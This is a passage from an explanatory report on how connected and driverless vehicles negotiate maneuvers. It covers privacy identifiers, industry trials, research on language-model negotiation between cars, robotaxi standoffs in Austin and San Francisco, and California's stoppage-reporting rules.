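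Privacy rules make this harder. A car that used one identifier all day would let anyone with a few receivers record its journeys, so V2X systems change identifiers regularly. If two cars each change identifiers every five minutes, at unrelated times, the chance that at least one changes during a 4-second maneuver is about 2 × 4/300, or 2.7%. For an 8-second maneuver, it is about 5%.

In the lane-change protocol of Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, every message in a maneuver carries both cars' identifiers. If the requesting car changes its identifier while the gap is opening, its next confirmation appears to come from an unknown car, and the cooperating car receives nothing more under the old identifier. Missing messages do not end the maneuver, so without an extra rule the cooperating car would hold its lower speed until the timeout.

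If vehicles keep their identifiers during a maneuver, as ETSI suggests, they need a firm limit on how long they can delay changing them. Otherwise, an attacker could track a car by sending it one request after another. Alternatively, a car could change its identifier as usual and send the new one, encrypted, to its partner. The maneuver's number would also have to change, or anyone listening could use it to link the two identifiers.

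### Cars outside the negotiation

An agreement between two cars does not bind a third. When the cooperating car opens a gap, a human driver in the lane on the other side may move into it first. The requesting car then has to stay where it is, even though the cooperating car slowed down to make room for it.

A cooperating car can reduce the risk by opening the gap directly beside the requesting car and no earlier than necessary. It can also decline to reopen a gap that another driver has taken, since a second gap may attract another driver. ETSI requires cooperating vehicles to be able to perceive unconnected ones, and suggests that they share what their sensors detect.

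Connected vehicles can sometimes negotiate a maneuver even when there are unconnected vehicles among them. In ETSI's Group Start use case, cars waiting at a red light agree to set off together when it turns green. If the third car in a line of seven cannot take part, the two in front of it form one group and the four behind it form another, which starts independently. The second group still has to wait for the third car's human driver, so Group Start loses most of its benefit when unconnected cars are spread evenly through the queue.

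A connected car can accept a request that its human driver then ignores, so ETSI wants maneuver messages to show whether a human or the software is driving. A requesting car can then choose an automated partner, or wait until its sensors detect the gap before relying on the agreement.

### Trials with several makers

The largest early test of maneuvers between independently built cars was the Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge, held near Helmond in the Netherlands in May 2016. Ten teams brought vehicles with their own control systems. In one scenario, two lines of vehicles had to merge before a closed lane. Vehicles in one line opened gaps and signaled when it was safe to merge, and each vehicle in the other line moved into the gap in front of its assigned partner. In another scenario, vehicles coordinated to pass through a T-junction. The team from Halmstad University in Sweden won.

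The challenge showed that different teams' vehicles could carry out a joint maneuver. But the organizers had prescribed the messages and the sequence of steps, so the teams did not have to reconcile different ideas of what a request or an acceptance means. The teams also had a common incentive to cooperate, since both partners could lose points if a merge failed.

The German project IMAGinE, which ran from 2016 to 2022, involved the car industry more closely. Its partners included Opel, BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen, the truck maker MAN, and the suppliers Bosch and Continental. They developed cooperative functions for maneuvers such as merging, overtaking and turning at junctions, and demonstrated them with test vehicles and in simulation. Competing manufacturers can evidently agree on a common way to negotiate, but doing so within a joint project is easier than making two products work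 together when neither company has seen the other's software.

IMAGinE was one of several projects with its own message format. ETSI reprints IMAGinE's proposal beside those of the French project PAC V2X and the European project TransAID, and tries to derive a common structure from them. If manufacturers did not wait for a standard, their vehicles might likewise use different formats.

In September 2024, ETSI and 5GAA held an interoperability event in Malaga, Spain, where 24 companies connected their equipment in pairs and ran more than 170 tests (ETSI, 2024). The success rate was 94%, so about ten tests failed. The tests covered security certificates, reports of detected objects and the protection of pedestrians and cyclists, but the stated scope did not include maneuver messages. Most participants supplied radios, software or test equipment, and a server could simulate vehicle positions.

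The event's results are encouraging for the lower levels of compatibility. But ETSI also observed a bit-level incompatibility in how perception messages were encoded, which shows that published standards leave room for error. Maneuver messages can fail in more ways, because a receiver can decode one perfectly and still be wrong about what the sender will do.

Later tests of maneuver messages with real vehicles include the cut-in tests reported in January 2026 and the Barcelona trial by Pons Serra and colleagues. Both examined how well the maneuver worked, not whether software written independently by competing makers was compatible. Heß and colleagues still came closest to testing compatibility, using a Renault and a Volkswagen whose software came from different organizations but followed a shared protocol.

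### Negotiating in plain language

Some researchers want cars to negotiate in ordinary language to avoid incompatible formats. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language*, argue that any vehicle with a suitable language model could understand such messages, whatever its sensors or planning software. A sentence about slowing down for an unsteady cyclist takes less than 100 bytes and conveys the plan and the reason for it. *LangCoop* (2025) makes the same case and adds that a remote operator or traffic manager could join the conversation.

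Language has one advantage over a fixed format. With a language model, a car can send the question "How much room do you need?" even if the fixed format has no field for the required gap. But language does not remove the underlying mismatches. For example, "I'll let you in" does not specify how large the gap will be, how long it will stay open, or whether the offer is a promise. Gao and colleagues themselves assume that machines have "a shared ontology", meaning a common set of concepts, which is much of what a standard provides.

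Cui, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CoopReflect*, tested whether language models can coordinate without such preparation. Simulated cars controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had to overtake, merge onto a highway and leave one. The table shows the share of cars that reached their target in time without a collision:

| | Overtaking | Merging | Highway exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no messages | 7% | 0% | 66% |
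| Untrained, with messages | 12% | 33% | 47% |
| Trained together, with messages | 96% | 93% | 81% |

Untrained cars often sent messages that made sense to a human but then did not drive accordingly. At the highway exit, they did worse with messages than without. After failed runs, the trained cars discussed what had gone wrong and agreed on a strategy for the next attempt. Newer models might need less practice, but these results suggest that cars need more than fluent messages to coordinate.

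The training also weakens the case for using language between cars from different manufacturers. The cars learned a joint strategy, and some ended up exchanging terse signals such as "hold" and "go", in effect a small protocol of their own. A car from another manufacturer would not have been part of the training discussions and might interpret "hold" differently. The study also assumes that the cars are cooperative.

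Slow computation is another obstacle. In these tests, each decision covered half a second of simulated driving but took about 10 seconds to compute, so the simulation was paused in the meantime. Cui and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to imitate the successful cars. In the negotiation scenarios, it took 0.14 to 0.20 seconds per decision and succeeded in 89–100% of cases. This is fast enough for many maneuvers, but because the small model learned from these particular scenarios, it loses some of the flexibility that makes language attractive.

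*CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) handles the delay differently, by having a language model negotiate in the background while faster software keeps driving the car. On 92 simulated tasks with two to eight cars, the system completed 80% without a collision or other failure, compared with 72% for a method based on traffic rules. The advantage came almost entirely from lane changes, where the success rates were 50% and 25%. At intersections, both methods succeeded 72% of the time. When the cars negotiated with all the others instead of only those in their way, they kept stopping and completed none of the tasks.

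*CoLMIN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lets each car propose several plans at once, because cars that propose only one tend to stick to it. The share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from 34% to 86%. Yet the cars completed 81% of tasks, only one percentage point more than with CoLMDriver. One likely reason is that the system carries out the best available plan even when the cars have not agreed. A negotiation took 9.5 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 132 meters. The fixed-format lane-change protocol can reach agreement in about 0.3 seconds.

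A language model managing a junction can be faster because it decides without holding a conversation. In *LIDSA* (2026), five models in this role averaged between 1.6 and 5.2 seconds per answer. But with every model, the slowest 5% of answers took at least 2.5 seconds, which leaves little time to react to a car that arrives unexpectedly.

The cars in CoLMDriver and CoLMIN also rely on a common evaluator to score proposed plans for safety, efficiency and agreement. In CoLMDriver, any car in the group can run it. Competing manufacturers would have to accept a rival's scores or agree on a neutral evaluator, which is a new form of the problem of incomparable costs.

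Incentives also affect negotiation between language models. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), one language model bargains over road space for automated vehicles and another for human-driven ones. When both had instructions to be fair, they agreed 99% of the time. When both had aggressive objectives, they agreed 35% of the time if the two groups differed in traffic density and 7% if the densities were equal. Each model represents a whole group of vehicles, as *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) explains for a similar design, so the percentages do not carry over to two cars at a merge. But a manufacturer would choose its model's instructions just as it chooses a cost limit, and would have the same reasons to make them selfish.

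Plain-language messages also give attackers more ways to mislead cars. In *SafeCoop*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of four cars in 32 critical situations and measured a driving score that combines progress and safety. Cooperation raised the score from 34.7 to 55.9, but false messages reduced it to 30.3, below the score without cooperation. A defense that compared messages with the car's own sensors and with other cars' reports restored the score to 51.3. The defense was much less reliable at identifying the attackers, scoring at best 67% on a measure that penalizes both missed attackers and false accusations.

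The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) concludes that deployment still requires a shared description of the situation, aligned timing, a reliable link to the vehicle's controls and separate safety checks. Language therefore seems better suited to slow and unusual encounters than to highway merges. Two vans stopped in a narrow street have time for a 10-second conversation about a fallen tree. They could still confirm the result in a fixed format that states which van will reverse, how far and by when.

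## Standoffs between driverless taxis on public roads

Driverless taxis from competing companies now share streets, and passers-by have filmed some of them blocking each other. In many of these scenes the vehicles are not waiting for each other, though news reports tend to call them all standoffs. A real standoff differs from a blocked road by having a circular wait, in which each vehicle waits for another in a closed loop. The other three conditions for deadlock hold in almost any traffic jam.

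### Three companies in one narrow street

In October 2026 pedestrians filmed a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab in a standoff. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls it the first three-way showdown on film. The fullest account is a user's post on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026). It places the scene in Austin, Texas, on a narrow street with cars parked on both sides, where the Waymo and the Zoox had met head-on. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept edging forward. The Cybercab repeatedly reversed to make room and drove forward again, without result.

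If that description is right, this was livelock, because at least two of the cars kept moving and none got through. The Cybercab gave up the road it was holding when it reversed, which can break a circular wait, but it restored the loop when it drove forward again. Software may have trouble detecting this pattern, because a timer that restarts whenever the car moves never runs out, and a detector that looks for nearly motionless cars can miss one that keeps creeping.

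Neither account quotes a company or reports how the standoff ended. The post also leaves out which side the Cybercab was on. If it was behind the Zoox, it had to back out first and the Zoox had to follow, which should have been easy because the Zoox drives equally well in both directions. If it was behind the Waymo, reversing would have helped only if the Waymo had backed up too.

According to the post, Austin is the only city where all three companies run robotaxi services. Tesla opened Cybercab rides to the public there on September 4, less than two months before the video appeared.

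### A Cybercab between two Waymos

In another Austin case, a Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Tesla Cybercab, while a second Waymo came up behind the Cybercab (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*). Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab, posted a photo on November 3, 2026. Alvarez does not report how long the cars stayed there or how they got out.

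The Cybercab could drive forward only if the front Waymo moved, and backward only if the rear one did. The rear Waymo was waiting for the Cybercab. But the front Waymo had just come from the junction, so it could perhaps have backed up toward the junction or moved into the correct lane. If either path was clear, the three cars were not strictly deadlocked, because the front Waymo could move without waiting for the others.

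### Waymos that blocked other Waymos

The best-documented standoff involved only one company. On December 6, 2025, three Waymos blocked a residential street in San Francisco. According to Waymo's statement in *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025), two of them, both unoccupied, had made "minor contact at a low speed" during a multi-point turn. The third was coming downhill and could not get past.

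KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* reports that a man in a yellow vest came to deal with the cars. Conrad, writing for a local website, says a worker directed the turning car to back out. Waymo's roadside team later drove the vehicles to the depot.

Zhou points out that the video shows only the aftermath. The first two cars may have stopped because they had touched, rather than because each expected the other to give way. The third was stuck behind them but was not necessarily part of a loop of cars waiting for each other.

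Zhou also describes an earlier video, from November 2024, that looks more like mutual waiting. Two Waymos stood behind an Amazon van. A third, coming the other way, had stopped while apparently trying to pass the van, and a fourth was stuck behind the third. This resembles the head-on meeting on a single-track road that A-DRIVE is meant to resolve, except that here a parked van had narrowed the road.

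### One obstacle and a queue

In November 2026, 23 Waymos lined up behind a van in San Francisco. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, explains that the van had apparently parked in their lane and that a double solid line kept them from passing it. A Tesla driver came across the Waymos following the van in a procession, so the van had evidently driven on and this was an ordinary delay rather than a deadlock.

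A video from May 20, 2026 is harder to interpret. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver who was stuck behind two stationary Waymos at a traffic light for ten green phases before she called 911. The reported total of 50 minutes depends on her account, because the video lasts only 91 seconds. Ten cycles of a typical light take 15 to 20 minutes, so the 50 minutes may include the wait after her call. The two Waymos were probably not in deadlock with each other, because cars facing the same green light do not normally need each other's road space.

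The most serious case of this kind involved one driverless car, a Waymo that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin on March 1, 2026. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) reports that the car had stopped sideways during a U-turn and that a police officer scanned a code on it to reach Waymo's staff. The ambulance was behind the car and was probably not the reason it had stopped.

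### The power cut and the fireworks

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions until they got an answer.

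Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each lasted at least two minutes. Just over 800 Waymos entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so they stopped about twice each on average. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, confuses stops with cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 instances, and the stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

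Most of the delay came from an overloaded help desk, not from deadlock. Smith noted that some robotaxis blocked others, so deadlocks may also have formed.

On July 4, 2026, traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures trapped about a dozen Waymos after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Some stood still for so long that their batteries ran out. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that clearing the vehicles took several hours.

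A car with a flat battery cannot drive on when the surrounding traffic clears, so it remains an obstacle until a tow truck or a roadside crew removes it.

### Where negotiation would have helped

| Incident | Probable type | Would negotiation by radio have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies, Austin, October 2026 | Livelock | Probably, if all three cars had used the same protocol |
| Cybercab between two Waymos, November 2026 | Driving error, then a blocked lane | Perhaps with the recovery, but not with the wrong turn |
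| Three Waymos, December 2025 | Minor collision and a blocked third car | Perhaps before the contact, but hardly after it |
| Two Waymos at a light, May 2026 | Stalled cars, cause unclear | Probably not |
| 23 Waymos behind a van, November 2026 | One obstacle | No, but a warning could have diverted later cars |
| Ambulance in Austin, March 2026 | One stalled car | Probably not |
| Power cut, December 2025 | Overloaded remote assistance | Very little |
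| Fireworks jam, July 2026 | Congestion, then flat batteries | Very little |

In the October standoff, the cars needed a decision about which one should back out, how far, and when the others should move. They were almost stationary, so even a slow negotiation would have been fast enough. But an agreement between two cars would not have resolved the standoff if the third was in the way.

In the November case, the cars had little to negotiate about priority, since the Waymo was in the wrong lane. A message to the Cybercab that the Waymo was about to back up could still have kept both cars from starting to maneuver.

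A simpler kind of cooperation could have shortened the queue behind the van. The first Waymo could have reported the blocked lane so that some of the other 22 could take another street. A company can pass on such a warning through its own computers, without a radio link between cars.

During the power cut, most of the other vehicles had human drivers, so robotaxis that negotiated only with each other would still have had to judge when to enter a junction without working signals. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about the outage so that they could cross without asking. The useful measures for the fireworks jam were to send fewer cars into the area and to keep them out of junctions until their exits were clear.

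### Whether these companies use V2V

No public evidence shows that Waymo, Zoox or Tesla robotaxis negotiate maneuvers with other vehicles by radio. The post about the October standoff claims that cars of different brands cannot communicate or coordinate in any way, but it cites no company as a source. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told Zhou that in close quarters "each vehicle acts independently to stay safe".

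In its public explanations, Waymo describes links between its cars and the company, but not between cars. At a hearing in March 2026, its product director Chinmay Jain said that the company could now tell the whole fleet about a regionwide outage, so that cars at traffic lights that had lost power would not need remote assistance. This helps coordinate the fleet, but it does not let two cars agree on which one reverses.

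The cars may still carry V2X equipment. A car could receive hazard warnings by radio, or share road closures through its company's computers, and still rely only on its own sensors to decide what to do in each encounter. The December 2025 standoff suggests that belonging to the same fleet is not enough to keep cars from blocking each other. Waymo could introduce negotiation among its own cars without waiting for a standard or a competitor's consent.

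### A shared protocol or better yielding

The post about the October standoff describes it as a structural problem because each company's software makes its own decisions and the companies have no common way to negotiate priority. Banafa argues that human drivers settle such encounters through eye contact and body language, while robotaxis rely on rigid rules and so can hesitate when several of them meet.

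A stronger argument for radio is that it can convey what sensors cannot detect. Suppose a Waymo and a Zoox meet between parked cars. The Waymo has a gap 10 meters behind it, while the Zoox has three cars behind it and no gap for 60 meters. The Waymo should reverse, but the Zoox may block its view of the three cars. The Zoox could report them in one short message.

The opposing view is that robotaxis have to manage without radio, because most of the vehicles they meet will not have compatible radios for years. A car that can pass a delivery driver in a narrow street should also be able to pass another robotaxi. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, described such incidents to KTVU as growing pains and noted that engineers can correct the software and update every car in the fleet. That is much quicker than getting competing companies to adopt a standard. Waymo updated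 its fleet's software after the power cut.

Skills that robotaxis learned with human drivers may not transfer to encounters with other robotaxis. Herger points out that robotaxis were trained for the erratic behavior of people and now meet machines that are erratic in a different way. Suppose a car waits 5 seconds for the other driver to act, then creeps forward, and stops if the other vehicle also moves. This works well with most people, because one driver usually waves, reverses or loses patience first. Two robotaxis with the same rule would creep forward together, stop together, and try again 5 seconds later.

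Random waiting times would break this symmetry without radio. A-DRIVE's sensor-based version would also break it if all companies used the same waiting times. A sensor-based solution therefore also needs some agreement between companies, but much less than a message standard requires.

Traffic law can resolve some standoffs. In California, when a hill road is too narrow for two vehicles to pass, the one going downhill must yield and, if necessary, back up. Each company could program this rule independently. However, the rule does not help on a level street, and a robotaxi with a queue behind it may be unable to back up.

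The companies could also connect their operations centers. Stationary cars can wait several seconds, so they do not need a direct radio link. California already requires a similar connection for emergencies. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local officials can send a manufacturer an electronic order to clear an area, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Companies could use a similar channel to tell each other that two of their cars were blocking each other, but they would still need a rule for which car backs up.

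The cases reported so far favor improving how the cars yield over creating a protocol between manufacturers. Most involved one company's cars, a single obstacle or overloaded staff, and such a protocol would have changed little. The October standoff is the main exception, but the evidence for it is one witness's description of a video.

### What companies have to report

California has two sets of rules on stopped robotaxis. The first comes from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). It defines a "stoppage event" as a stop that lasts a minimum time and in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. Stops of 30 seconds or more count toward fleet totals. Companies must also report each stop of two minutes or more in passenger service individually, with the time, the place, what the car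 was blocking and how the stop ended. They submit the data every quarter.

The second set of rules comes from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which adopted it in April 2026 and is phasing it in. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies must report a "vehicle immobilization", which is a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the driverless car or drive it in person or remotely.

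For a robotaxi in passenger service that stands still in a traffic lane, the rules work out like this:

| How the standoff ends | Utilities Commission | DMV |
|---|---|---|
| The cars resolve it themselves after 10 minutes | No report | No report |
| Remote advice ends it after 90 seconds | Fleet totals | No report |
| Remote advice ends it after 5 minutes | Fleet totals and individual report | No report |
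| An employee drives one car away after 20 minutes | Fleet totals and individual report | Immobilization report |

The Commission does not count a car as stopped while it is yielding to another road user. If the car then cannot continue without help, the Commission counts the event from the moment the car first stopped. A livelock could still go uncounted, because a stoppage ends when the car moves again. A car that reverses and advances every minute might never reach the two-minute threshold.

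The power cut shows how much the choice of definition matters. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox had asked the Commission to collect data only on cars that needed manual retrieval, which is close to the definition the DMV later adopted. By that measure, only about 63 of the 1,593 stoppages, or 4%, would have counted.

Neither the Commission nor the DMV requires details that would identify a standoff between vehicles from different companies. The Commission's minimum list does not include which other vehicles were involved. The DMV asks whether several vehicles from the same manufacturer were immobilized at once, which would cover three Waymos but not a Waymo, a Zoox and a Cybercab. These California rules also do not apply to the standoffs in Austin. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not standoffs without contact.

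Reported data may also stay confidential. In January 2026 Waymo refused to disclose its stoppage numbers in a public conference with the Commission, arguing that they were a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The figure was public by the city's hearing in March, but Waymo still declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

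### Why videos give no rate

The DMV had learned of immobilizations only through social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly. San Francisco's transportation authority warned in 2023 that the known incidents were probably a fraction of the total, because most happened late at night when few people were around to see them. But a funny video can make one incident seem like many. The clip of the three Waymos in December 2025 received more than 4 million views.

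Even a complete count of standoffs would not give a rate, because that also requires the number of encounters that went smoothly, and nobody films those. Five standoffs in 10,000 narrow-street meetings between robotaxis would be a rate of 1 in 2,000, while five in a million meetings would be 1 in 200,000.

The number of times robotaxis meet also grows faster than the fleets. If two companies each double their fleets on the same streets, their cars will meet about four times as often. Standoffs between them could then quadruple even if the software is no worse at handling them. To measure progress, regulators would need to know how often robotaxis met where only one could pass, and how many of those meetings ended without help.
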